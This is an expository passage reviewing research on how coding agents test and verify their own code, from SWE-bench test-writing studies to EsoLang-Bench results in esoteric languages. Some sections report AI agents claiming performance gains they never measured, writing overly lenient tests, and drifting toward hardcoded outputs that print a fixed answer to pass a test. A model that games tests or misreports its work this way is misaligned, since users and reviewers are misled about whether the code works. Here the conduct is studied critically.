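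The experiment also can't rule out a modest benefit from tests. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of being told not to write tests runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Together, the two models given this instruction lost 113 issues and gained 91, a difference that could be due to chance. Kimi K2 Thinking also read 49.0% fewer input tokens, and DeepSeek read 32.9% fewer.

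The experiment also didn't compare running code with not running it. Chen, Peng and colleagues counted only new Python files with names that marked them as tests. An agent that created none could still run the project's existing tests or try out a function from the command line. Agents also often used their test files to inspect the program rather than to check it. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for an issue it solved, they contained an average of 20 statements that printed a value and only five assertions. The 2.4% for GPT-5.2 therefore doesn't show how much the model checked its work.

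### Keeping the test separate from the fix

Tao and colleagues studied the effect of having a separate agent write the tests. In their system, ExecCritic, a test agent reads the issue and the original code and writes a test without seeing any attempted fix. The system accepts the test only if it fails on the original code. A repair agent then writes a fix, and the system runs the test on it. If the test fails, the repair agent sees the output and can revise the fix up to five times, but it can't change the test. Once the test passes, the system submits the fix.

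In one case, an issue in the web framework Django, the code had to raise an error if an argument had the wrong type. The first fix checked the type only under the condition `if real_apps`, which is false for an empty list, so an empty list raised no error. The test failed, and the repair agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`.

A test that fails on the original code may still demand the wrong behaviour. To measure how often the tests were good, Tao and colleagues also ran them on the project's real fix, which neither agent could see. They then compared different sources of tests on SWE-bench Verified, using the same repair agent, an untrained Qwen-3.5-35B:

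| Source of the tests | Issues with a test that failed on the original code and passed on the real fix | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B, untrained | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own tests | – | 69.4% |

Tests from the untrained model did more harm than good. The harm was probably limited because the repair agent could submit a fix that failed the test, and because its first fix was kept whenever the test agent produced no acceptable test.

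A test can pass on the real fix without covering everything the issue requires. GPT-5.6-sol's tests passed this check far more often than the trained Qwen model's, but they added only 1.2 points to the share of issues solved. On the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro, where a fix must satisfy more tests, GPT-5.6-sol's tests raised its own success rate from 61.6% to 62.3%, compared with 73.4% when it had the benchmark's tests.

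Tao and colleagues also trained the repair agent. Together, the two trained agents solved 72.6% of the issues, 11.4 points more than the untrained repair agent without tests. Of that gain, 7.1 points came from better first fixes and 4.3 from the tests and revisions. The full system also used more computation, and they don't claim that it would beat a simpler method given the same amount of computation. The test agent was trained only on Python. In other languages, its rate of good tests ranged from 66.7% in Rust to 2.4% in Java, though the issues also differed.

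Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, used a different kind of separation that needs no new tests. After an agent writes a fix, their system RETRACE gives the same model the fix and the surrounding code but hides the issue. The model describes the problem it infers the fix addresses, then compares that description with the real issue. For the shop's discount, it might write that the change applies to orders of 100 euros or more, which conflicts with the requirement that orders exceed 100 euros.

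A second check works in the other direction, reconstructing the reasoning from the issue to the intended fix without using the finished code. If either check finds a mismatch, the agent receives a plan for revising the fix. The table compares RETRACE with Self-Refine, an ordinary review of the fix against the issue.

| Model and agent program | Issues | Original agent | With Self-Refine | With RETRACE |
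|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, mini-SWE-agent | 500 | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 500 | 75.8% | 74.0% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, OpenHands | 120 | 37.5% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5, OpenHands | 120 | 62.5% | 64.2% | 70.0% |

In the first two rows, Self-Refine had a similar computing budget but lowered the success rate, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain RETRACE's gains. The third row is weaker evidence for separation because ordinary review also produced most of the improvement, and RETRACE solved only four more issues. Li and colleagues ran each configuration once, so a difference this small may be due to chance.

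### Training models to write better tests

Developers can train one model to write both code and tests instead of adding a separate agent. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 32-billion-parameter model. The model writes a program and some tests, runs the tests, and uses the results to write the next version. Training rewarded it for a correct final program, for improving its program from one version to the next, and for writing tests that a known correct solution passed.

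On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the model trained with ReVeal solved 34.8% with its first program and 38.7% after up to 25 rounds, although its training used at most three. Revision broke none of its correct programs. The same starting model, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to write one program per problem, solved 32.8%, so part of ReVeal's advantage came from a better first program.

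With up to eight rounds, a model rewarded only for its final result solved 36.1% of problems and broke 1.3% of its correct programs. Adding rewards for improvement and for valid tests raised the share solved to 37.7%, and the model no longer broke any correct programs.

The reward for valid tests discourages wrong expected values like the 90 in the shop example. It doesn't directly encourage tests that catch mistakes, because a correct solution also passes trivial tests. Jin and colleagues partly compensate for this by also rewarding tests when the next version of the program improves.

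In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for writing tests that catch mistakes. For each fix the model wrote, a program created variants with deliberate faults, for example by changing a boundary condition. The model earned a reward when its test rejected variants that the benchmark's tests also rejected. It lost reward if its test accepted a wrong fix or rejected a correct one.

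The median test contained no assertions before training and 11 afterwards. On a fixed collection of fixes, the share of correct fixes that the tests accepted rose from 68.0% to 80.0%, and the share of wrong fixes they accepted fell from 30.0% to 12.6%. T/F therefore rose from about 2.3 to 6.3. But only 41.7% of the fixes that the trained model's tests accepted were correct. By the precision formula, this implies that only about one in ten fixes in the collection was correct.

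Better checking also led to more solved issues. The original model solved 31.9% of 270 SWE-bench Verified issues that were not used for training. When the trained model checked the original model's fixes, the rate rose to 36.5%. When the trained model both wrote and checked the fixes, the rate was 43.0%, so better checking accounts for a little under half of the total gain.

The improvement was smaller for unfamiliar mistakes. The trained model's tests rejected 91.0% of variants with the kinds of fault used in training, but only 74.0% of wrong fixes that other models had written in the ordinary way. As with planted errors in a chain of thought, results on artificial faults probably overstate how well a model catches real ones.

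### Accepted code that doesn't do what it claims

A claim that a change makes a program faster should be relatively easy to check by running the old and new versions on the same input and comparing their speed. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 changes that coding agents had proposed to speed up software in public repositories. Only 11% included a performance test or benchmark.

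Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 of the changes that projects had *merged*, or accepted into their code. They timed the old and new versions 12 times each at three workload sizes. A change met their criterion if, at the largest size, it made the code at least 5% faster, the difference was statistically reliable, and the result was consistent with any specific speed-up the agent had claimed.

Of the 30 changes, 18 met the criterion. Three made the code faster but by less than claimed, six produced no significant gain of at least 5%, and three made it slower. These figures can't be used to estimate the success rate of all merged changes, because Qi and colleagues chose ones that were practical to run and that changed a test.

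The agents' own tests would rarely have revealed the difference. In 17 of the 28 cases where those tests could run on the old code, they passed there too. Tests that check only whether the results stay the same normally pass on both versions, but they don't show that the new code is faster. Some performance tests were far too lenient. One, in a change to the build tool Rsbuild, allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that had taken about 0.04 milliseconds before the change.

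Sometimes the agent measured the wrong thing. For one proposed change to an add-on for the 3D program Blender, it ran the same version of the code for both the before and after measurements. The project rejected the change, and Qi and colleagues found that it made the benchmark 57 times slower.

They also generated new tests for the changed lines in the 30 merged cases. In 14 of them, the change altered the program's behaviour in a way that its description didn't mention. In one Java library, a faster search failed to find a key if the keys had been added in descending order, a case the agent's tests didn't include. So merged code that passes all its tests may still be neither faster nor correct.

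### When another attempt is worth making

In Arimbur's HumanEval experiment, the chance that another repair would work fell quickly. The seven models failed a total of 229 problems on their first attempts. The first repair solved 34% of these. The second solved 14% of those that remained, the third 12% and the fourth 4%. Early repairs fixed the easier errors, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models got worse at repairing.

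The type of error also matters. Across the models, repairs fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors, 66% of syntax errors and 45% of failed assertions. An error message about an undefined name identifies the fault, whereas a failed assertion may show only that the result was wrong. When Arimbur asked three of the models to work out the cause before changing the code, their gain from two repairs was 1.8 to 5.5 points larger. But first-attempt scores varied by up to three points between runs of the same model, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

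Starting again can be better than repairing if the model can't use the error message. Arimbur compared a first attempt followed by up to four repairs with five independent attempts. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, independent attempts solved 79.9% of problems and repair solved 76.8%. Repair did better for two stronger models and equally well for a third, while using fewer tokens in every case. The independent attempts also used more random sampling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the error messages.

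Having the same agent review its fix again is much less promising. Mohsin and colleagues had an agent submit a fix for each issue in SWE-bench Verified and then check it up to three times, reading code and running tests. With these reviews, the agent solved 36.8% of the issues and took more than four times as many steps as a single attempt without them, which solved 37.8%. The agent left the code unchanged in between 78% and 85% of the reviews. Independent retries solved 44.2% and took fewer steps than the repeated reviews.

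The best method in that experiment solved 52.8%, using about as many steps as the independent retries. It tried fixes in different places and ran each test with and without the fix, giving no credit for a test that passed both times. Part of the gain may come from the wider search. But comparing the two runs takes little compute and exposes tests that can't show whether the fix works, and the agent can do it without knowing the correct answer.

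Another attempt is therefore easiest to justify when a run has produced useful new information, such as a crash or a failure in one of the project's existing tests. If the model's own test fails, the model should compare the test with the requirement before changing the code, because the test may be wrong. If the test passes but the model wrote it from the same understanding as the code, repeating the loop will probably add little. The extra computation is better used for a test by an agent that hasn't seen the fix, or for a fresh attempt.

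## The same problems in familiar and unfamiliar languages

Most of the experiments with running code used Python, a language very familiar to models. Sharma and Chopra's EsoLang-Bench also tests models in much less familiar languages. It uses the same 80 programming problems in Python, JavaScript and five *esoteric languages*, which their inventors designed to be odd or hard rather than useful. If a model solves a problem in Python but fails it in an esoteric language, it can evidently interpret the task and find a method that works, so the failure comes from expressing that method in the other language.

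### Five languages and a very short program

The last column of the table gives the number of GitHub repositories tagged with each language's name, the rough measure of familiarity described earlier. For comparison, Sharma and Chopra count 684,596 repositories for Python and 648,084 for JavaScript.

| Language | How a program works | Tagged repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them | 2,028 |
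| Whitespace | All commands consist of spaces, tabs and newlines | 125 |
| Befunge-98 | Commands lie on a two-dimensional grid, and execution can move across it in four directions | 86 |
| Unlambda | There are no variables, so even numbers have to be built by applying functions to other functions | 25 |
| Shakespeare | The program is a play whose characters are the variables, and compliments and insults set their values | 11 |

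All five languages are *Turing-complete*, so with enough time and memory they can compute anything Python can. Every problem in the benchmark therefore has a solution in every language.

Brainfuck shows how much work a simple task can take. Each memory cell holds a number from 0 to 255, starting at 0, and a pointer marks the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer right and left, while `+` and `-` raise or lower the current cell by 1. The comma reads one character of input and stores its numerical code, and the full stop prints the character whose code is in the cell. Commands between `[` and `]` repeat until the current cell is 0. Here is a first attempt at adding two integers, from an example by Sharma and Chopra:

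```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

One of the tests for this problem has the input `5 7`. The program then runs as follows:

1. `,` reads the character "5", which has the code 53, into the first cell.
2. `>,` moves to the second cell and reads the next character. This is the space, which has the code 32.
3. `[<+>-]` adds 1 to the first cell and takes 1 from the second, 32 times over. The cells now hold 85 and 0.
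4. `<.` moves back to the first cell and prints the character with the code 85, which is "U".

The right answer is 12. A correct program would have to skip the space, read the "7", and subtract 48 from each code to get 5 and 7. It would then have to add them and split 12 into the characters "1" and "2", although Brainfuck has no command for division. Other tests for the same problem include negative numbers and 999 + 1, whose result is too big for one cell. In Python, the whole program is `a, b = map(int, input().split())` followed by `print(a + b)`. In an earlier version of the paper, Sharma and Chopra attribute most failures in Brainfuck to reading and printing decimal numbers.

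Befunge-98 is difficult in a different way. This program prints "Hello World!":

```
"!dlroW olleH">:#,_@
```

The quotation marks put the characters on a stack, from which a program can take only the top item. Execution moves right, copies the top character (`:`), skips the comma (`#`) and reaches `_`, which sends it left unless the copy is zero. On the way left, the comma runs and prints the character, and `>` then turns execution right again for the next one. When the stack is empty, `_` lets execution continue right to `@`, which ends the program. To trace this by reading, a model has to track the direction of execution, because the comma prints only when execution is moving left.

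### How the benchmark works

The 80 problems fall into four tiers of 20. Easy problems include adding two integers, reversing a line of text and counting vowels. Medium problems combine a few such operations, and include computing a factorial and finding the second-largest distinct number in a list, much like the `second_largest` example. Hard problems include counting prime numbers, and Extra-Hard problems include finding the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list. Sharma and Chopra assigned the tiers before running any model, by judging the algorithm each problem needs.

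Each problem has six tests, and a program gets credit only if its output matches the expected text byte for byte on all six.

For each esoteric language, the prompt contains 80 to 140 lines of documentation covering the commands, the rules of execution, short examples and common mistakes. One of the two researchers wrote working solutions to most of the problems using the same documentation and an interpreter. The documentation can therefore be enough, but the researcher could run and correct each draft, which a model that has to answer in one attempt can't do.

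The five models are OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.4 (at its highest reasoning setting), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. They had no tools or web access, and each response was limited to 32,000 tokens. Sharma and Chopra prompted them in five ways. In the *zero-shot* condition, the model receives the documentation and the problem and writes one program. In the *few-shot* condition, it also receives three solved examples in the same language. The other three methods run the program and let the model revise it.

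### From 100% to 11.2%

The best models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the five esoteric languages, the highest score with any method was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 with feedback from the interpreter. No model solved any problem above the Easy tier in these languages. Coding agents do far better when they can use tools. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reports 99.7% for GPT-5.4 on the same problems in four of the five languages.

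The comparison with Python is stronger than in the first version of the work because every language now has the same 80 problems, so a difference in the tasks can no longer explain the gap. According to Sharma and Chopra's abstract for ICLR 2026, the familiar-language figure in the first version was 85–95% on HumanEval and MBPP, which contain different problems from those used for the unfamiliar languages.

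GPT-5.4's score of 11.2% on Befunge-98 is nine problems out of 80. All nine were among the 20 Easy problems, so it solved 45% of those and none of the other 60. The fall would have been much smaller on a benchmark with only Easy problems, so 11.2% is not a general success rate for Befunge-98.

The complete failure above the Easy tier also doesn't necessarily mean the models knew nothing useful. Longer programs offer more chances to make a mistake, and one mistake is usually enough to fail a test. If a model gets each command right 99.9% of the time, it will write a 300-command program without error 74% of the time. At 99%, it will do so 5% of the time. A small loss of accuracy per command can therefore take a model from solving most problems of a given length to solving almost none.

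It is unclear which models produced these results. In the earlier version of the paper, Sharma and Chopra report the same figures throughout both main tables for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Three newer models are very unlikely to match all of their predecessors' scores by chance. The main finding still holds because the fall from Python to the esoteric languages is so large, but the scores are poor evidence about GPT-5.4 in particular.

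### Worked examples and extra samples

Sharma and Chopra report that the three worked examples raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Their table shows a smaller gain of 0.25 points. Across the 25 combinations of model and language, the models solved 26 problems out of 2,000 without examples and 31 with them. GPT-5.4 went from solving two problems to seven in Befunge-98, and the other 24 combinations showed no net change.

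According to the paper, the examples don't reveal solutions to the test problems, but the examples it lists are problems from the benchmark, such as "Sum Two Integers" in Brainfuck. If the models saw those solutions, they could have scored 3.8% by copying them. Yet they scored less than that in 20 of the 25 combinations, including 0% for every model in Whitespace. Perhaps the prompts contained other examples, or something prevented copied programs from passing. Either way, the result is weak evidence that examples can't help with an unfamiliar language.

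Examples did help in a study of four other esoteric languages, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025). According to Sharma and Chopra, accuracy in one of them, Pyth, rose from 16.7% to 30.8%. They note that Pyth is close to Python, so a model can use the examples to relate the new notation to a language it has already learned. A model can't do this with the five languages in their own study.

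Taking more samples didn't help much either. Sharma and Chopra drew eight samples per problem, with more randomness than in the main runs. For GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, pass@1 was 5.0% and pass@8 was 8.8% (seven problems). The model's successes were concentrated in a few problems, and its chance of success on nearly all the others was close to zero. If it had had a 5% chance of solving every problem on each try, it would have solved 34% of them within eight tries.

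In three of the five languages, no model solved any problem in eight samples. Only Whitespace and Unlambda had no zero-shot successes, so in at least one of these three languages some model had solved a problem zero-shot. The extra randomness may have made the programs worse, or the earlier successes may have been lucky, but it is hard to tell from one or two problems.

### Five rounds of feedback

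The three remaining methods all use the interpreter. After the model writes a program, the software runs the six tests and reports each test's input, expected output, actual output, error type and any error message. The model can revise its program up to five times, stopping early if all six tests pass.

In the simplest method, which Sharma and Chopra call *self-scaffolding*, this report goes straight back to the model. Another method adds a *critic*, a second call to a language model that reads the failing program and the report and gives advice in words rather than code. In the *planner–coder–critic chain*, one call writes the algorithm in pseudocode, a second translates it into the esoteric language, and a third sends an analysis of the failure back to the planner.

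The table adds up the problems solved by all five models, as implied by the paper's percentages. Each language column is out of 400.

| Method | Model calls per round | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare | Total out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1 (single attempt) | 8 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 26 |
| Three worked examples | 1 (single attempt) | 9 | 17 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 31 |
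| Interpreter feedback | 1 | 15 | 23 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 46 |
| Feedback with critic | 2 | 9 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| Planner, coder and critic | 3 | 12 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 |

Interpreter feedback did best overall, but it still left about 98% of the problems unsolved. The best single result was again GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, at 11.2%. The paper describes this as an order of magnitude above the zero-shot score, but its table gives that score as 2.5%, so the increase was about four and a half times, from two problems to nine.

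Much of that increase may come from having more attempts rather than from reading the feedback, since a model with five revisions can write six programs. GPT-5.4 solved seven problems with eight independent samples and no feedback, only two fewer than the nine solved with feedback. It also solved seven in a single attempt after seeing three worked examples. Measuring what the feedback contributes would require comparing it with the same number of fresh attempts, as Arimbur did in Python.

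Small differences in these tables also mean little. The first program in the feedback loop comes from the zero-shot prompt, and a success ends the loop, so revision can't undo it. But Kimi K2.5 solved two Befunge-98 problems zero-shot and none with feedback. This must be due to chance or a mistake in the table. A more detailed table in the earlier version gives two problems both zero-shot and with feedback.

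The feedback also showed the model the input and expected output of every test that decided the score, which is more than a user could normally provide. After the first round, a model could in principle have written a program that recognised the six inputs and printed the stored answers. The zero-shot condition may have had the same problem. The revised paper says the tests were withheld from the prompt, but the zero-shot prompt printed in the earlier version, which reports the same scores, includes them.

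### Why the critic didn't help

Sharma and Chopra conclude that the critic made no significant difference (p = 0.803), but their table suggests that feedback alone was better. With half as many calls, it solved more problems than the version with the critic in 12 of the 25 combinations and fewer in none. If the two methods were equally good, all 12 differences would favor the same method only about once in 2,000 times. The combinations share problems and models, so the evidence is weaker than that, but a p-value of 0.803 is hard to reconcile with these counts.

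The most likely reason is that the critic has no more information than the coder. Both get the same report, and explaining the failure requires knowledge of the language. For the short Brainfuck program above, an accurate report would show "U" where the test expected "12". A reader who knows Brainfuck can work out that the code for "U", 85, is the sum of the codes for "5" (53) and a space (32), so the program has added the space to the "5". A critic that misses this connection may suggest changing the loop, which works correctly, and the coder then has a wrong diagnosis as well as a faulty program.

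The way the method passed on the interpreter's report may have made this worse. The revised paper describes the critic's advice as an addition to that report. But the prompt printed in the earlier version gives the coder its previous program and the advice, without the report. If the experiment used that prompt, the coder received the exact outputs only when the critic's advice repeated them.

The planner has a different weakness. It writes an algorithm in pseudocode, which the best models can already do, as their Python scores show. The difficulty is in translating that algorithm into the esoteric language, which the chain leaves to a single call, as the simpler methods do.

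Sharma and Chopra also argue that their results set an upper limit for several published self-correction methods. Self-Refine, for example, gives a model only its own criticism, while their critic also gets the results of running the code. This argument assumes that a method with more information always does at least as well. That assumption is inconsistent with their results, in which adding a critic to the feedback lowered the number of problems solved from 46 to 30. Self-Refine would probably do badly on these problems too, but this would need to be tested directly.

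Repeated feedback can also lead a model away from a real solution. In the earlier version of the paper, Sharma and Chopra describe ten attempts by OpenAI's coding agent Codex to add two integers in Brainfuck. The first attempt handled only single digits. The second tried to split numbers into separate cells but failed on longer numbers. From the third attempt on, the agent increasingly tried programs that printed a fixed answer, such as "12", or repeated the input. A program that always prints "12" passes the first test, so a model that can't write a program that adds can mistake it for progress.

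The revised paper has a more encouraging example, in which a model starts with the short program traced above and solves the same problem after one round of feedback. But the feedback printed with the example can't have come from that program. It shows the wrong output for `5 7`, and it reports that the pointer moved outside the memory on another test, although the program never moves left of the first cell. The example shows the format of the feedback, but it isn't good evidence that one round is enough.

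### Code that doesn't parse and code that runs but is wrong

Most of the failed programs in Whitespace and Unlambda were invalid, so the interpreter rejected them before running them. Sharma and Chopra report that this happened to 100% of the Whitespace programs and 88–95% of the Unlambda programs by three of the models. In Brainfuck, only 12–20% of programs failed this way, and 55–65% ran to the end but gave wrong output.

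The exact share of each error type is uncertain. On the benchmark's project page, Sharma and Chopra attribute 83.9% of Brainfuck errors to wrong output and 74.6% of Unlambda errors to invalid code. They report that 93.4% of Befunge-98 errors occur while the program is running, often because it never stops, but in the earlier version of the paper, wrong output is much more common in that language. Across the sources, however, Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs usually run, while Whitespace and Unlambda programs usually don't.

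Sharma and Chopra link the two patterns to the amount of public code. In their view, models have seen enough Brainfuck and Befunge-98 to learn the syntax but not to write correct programs, and too little of the other three languages to learn even the syntax. Their repository counts don't fit this well, because Whitespace has more tagged repositories than Befunge-98. Shakespeare has the fewest, yet the project page lists most errors in Shakespeare programs as runtime errors.

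How strict each language is may explain more. A Brainfuck interpreter ignores every character that isn't one of the eight commands and rejects a program only if its brackets don't match. Most English sentences would count as valid Brainfuck. Nearly any grid of characters is likewise a valid Befunge-98 program. A low rate of rejected programs in these two languages therefore says little about how well the models have learned them. (Whether rarity or built-in difficulty causes the overall fall in success is a separate question.)

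The Whitespace result needs particular caution because the models often added an English introduction or code-block markers, even when the prompt asked for only spaces, tabs and newlines. Sharma and Chopra say both that the language ignores visible characters and that their interpreter rejects them. An English introduction ruins the program in either case, because the spaces between the words are commands.

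They also checked whether tokenisers, which convert text into tokens, were destroying the programs, and found that current ones preserve spaces, tabs and newlines. That check doesn't cover the software that handles a model's response. Such software often trims spaces and newlines from both ends of a text. The paper's sample Whitespace program starts with spaces and ends with newlines, so trimming would break even a perfect copy of it. The responses may not have been trimmed, but trimming would explain why no model scored in Whitespace even after seeing solved problems.

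The two kinds of error create different problems for a model that checks its own work. The interpreter detects every syntax error, and nobody has to know what the program should print. But the error message is little help if the model can't write valid code in that language. Arimbur's models fixed most of their syntax errors in Python, which they knew well, but in Whitespace they solved no problems even after five rounds of error messages.

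If the code runs but gives the wrong output, detecting the error requires knowing the right output. The unfamiliar language is not much of an obstacle here, because a model that can solve the problem in Python can work out that the input `5 7` should give 12. It could therefore write reliable tests without help from the benchmark, and running the program against them would be close to a perfect verifier. But by the formula for repeated tries, even a perfect verifier achieves almost nothing when the chance of writing a correct program is near zero.

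A model that checks its program only by reading it is worse off, because it can repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. For example, a model that thinks the comma in Brainfuck reads a whole number will write `,>,[<+>-]<.` to add 5 and 7, and will find nothing wrong when it rereads the program.

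## Coding agents in unfamiliar languages

In a June 2026 study, Sharma and colleagues gave six coding agents files to edit, a command line and unlimited test runs. With these tools, GPT-5.4 scored 99.7% in four esoteric languages, compared with at most 11.2% in any of them without tools. Some of the other agents gained almost nothing from the same tools, so the study gives some evidence about what the benefit of retrying depends on.

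### Eighty problems in one session

The models got these tools through three different programs. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini in OpenAI's Codex, and Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode. Sharma and colleagues left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

For each language, an agent worked through all 80 problems in a single session, in a fixed order from Easy to Extra-Hard. Files it wrote for one problem stayed in its workspace for the next. The problems came without test cases, so the agent had to invent its own inputs. It could run programs locally any number of times and see their output and error messages.

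The agent could submit up to three programs per problem to the six hidden tests. After a success or a third failure, it moved on and couldn't return. Sharma and colleagues write that a submission returned only the number of tests passed, although in the prompt they reproduce, the agent is told it will get a verdict on each test. Either way, the agent never saw the hidden inputs or the expected outputs.

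The table shows the percentage of problems solved, next to the agents' published scores on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real Python issues.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
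| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

The agents' scores span 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 88.4 points on the esoteric languages. The ranking also changes. Kimi K2.5 beats Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini on the Python issues but comes last on the esoteric languages. The SWE-bench scores are only roughly comparable, because the two GPT-5.4 scores come from an independent leaderboard and the rest from the models' developers. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the scores span 33.3 points and the ranking is much closer to the one in the table.

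The wide spread is partly due to how much the problems have in common. Most of the Brainfuck problems require reading and printing decimal numbers. An agent that has working code for this can reuse it, while an agent without it will fail nearly all the problems. The 80 results in each language are therefore far from independent.

The scores are very stable, though. Sharma and colleagues ran three separate sessions for each agent and language, and the number solved never varied by more than two. Opus 4.6 solved 64, 63 and 64 Brainfuck problems, whereas an independent 80% chance on each problem would typically produce three totals spanning about six. Each agent must therefore have solved nearly the same problems every time, and a fourth session would probably have added very little.

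### The same models with and without tools

Two of the models also appear in Sharma and Chopra's tests without tools. The table compares each model's best result in those tests, across all prompting methods, with its result as an agent.

| Problems solved out of 80 | GPT-5.4 without tools | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5 without tools | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 5 | 79 | 0 | 4 |
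| Befunge-98 | 9 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 80 | 0 | 25 |
| Shakespeare | 2 | 80 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-5.4 went from 6.2% to 98.8% in Brainfuck and from 0% to 100% in Whitespace. Kimi K2.5 improved substantially only in Whitespace.

Some of GPT-5.4's rise may come from a change of model, because its scores without tools may be GPT-5.2's. Kimi may be the better comparison, because its scores in both columns may come from the same model. The scores without tools were first published for Kimi K2 Thinking, and the agent study lists its "Kimi K2.5" as `kimi-k2-thinking`.

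The two protocols differ in many ways besides the tools:

| | Without tools | As an agent | Did anyone test its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model writes a program | As text in its response | By editing files and running commands | Only together with the next row |
| Writing a generator in another language | Impossible | Allowed | Yes |
| Test runs | Up to six programs, run only on the scoring tests | Unlimited, on inputs the agent chooses | Yes, with caps on the number of runs |
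| Feedback from the scoring tests | Inputs, expected outputs and actual outputs | Number of tests passed | No |
| Programs scored per problem | Up to six | Up to three | Partly, in a stricter version |
| Memory between problems | None | Files and conversation persist | No |
| Output limit | 32,000 tokens per response | 32,000 tokens per turn, with many turns | No |
| Documentation and instructions | 80–140 lines on the language | A different reference text, plus orders to test thoroughly and not give up | No |
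| Interpreters | For example, Befunge-98 programs stop after 200,000 steps | Programs stop after 10 million steps | No |
| Randomness in sampling | Low | The agent software's default | No |
| Agent software | None | Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode | Yes, for two agents |

Two of these differences, less information from the scoring tests and fewer scored attempts, made the agents' task harder, so they can't explain the improvement. The stricter version, which allowed at most three local runs and one submission per problem, lowered the agents' scores but left their ranking much the same.

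The interpreters may affect the results in ways that are hard to judge. One of Sharma and Chopra's sample programs in Shakespeare sets a variable with the line "You are 72." According to the prompt in the agent study, this line is invalid and numbers must be built from nouns and adjectives, so the agents had to write a stricter form of the language.

Access to an interpreter alone doesn't explain the improvement. In March 2026, Sharma and Chopra tested two agents that could already run their programs. Codex with a version of GPT-5.2 solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems, and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 solved 12.5%. They concluded on their project page that performance with tools was still far below that in mainstream languages. Three months later, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reached 80%. The newer model probably contributed, but the protocol had also changed, so it isn't clear how much.

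### A program that writes the program

The best agents mostly wrote *generators*, Python programs that output Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, instead of writing that code themselves. This technique is called *metaprogramming*, and nothing in the prompt suggested it.

Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, and the longest was 115 bytes. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, it first submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python library for generating Brainfuck, and the resulting 24,500-byte program passed all six tests.

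A second account by Sharma and colleagues, based on a session transcript, differs in that Opus had already written a simple generator before its first submission. That submission passed two of six tests. The generator stored each number in one cell, which can't hold anything above 255, and couldn't handle minus signs. Such a program gets 5 + 7 and 0 + 0 right but fails the other four tests, which include −3 + 10 and 999 + 1. Opus identified both faults and rewrote the generator.

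The main job of a generator is to keep track of positions. Here is a very small one, simplified from the kind the agents wrote:

```python
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code, self.pos = "", 0

    def goto(self, cell):
        step = cell - self.pos
        self.code += ">" * step if step > 0 else "<" * -step
        self.pos = cell

    def add_into(self, src, dst):
        self.goto(src); self.code += "[-"
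        self.goto(dst); self.code += "+"
        self.goto(src); self.code += "]"
```

Calling `add_into(7, 2)` on a new `BF` object produces `>>>>>>>[-<<<<<+>>>>>]`, which adds the number in cell 7 to the one in cell 2. Python computes the distances between cells, so the agent no longer has to count arrows. If the agent later decides to store the number in cell 9 instead of cell 7, it changes one argument.

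Opus built larger operations from small ones like these. To get past the limit of 255, it stored each decimal digit in its own cell, with another cell for the sign, and added numbers digit by digit with a carry, as people do on paper. The resulting Brainfuck is very long, but this hardly matters because the agent only has to get the Python right.

Opus reused the library for the rest of the session, including for a 27,631-byte program for the next problem, multiplication. GPT-5.4 independently arrived at a similar design, with a Python class that tracked the pointer and named each cell.

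### Taking the generator away

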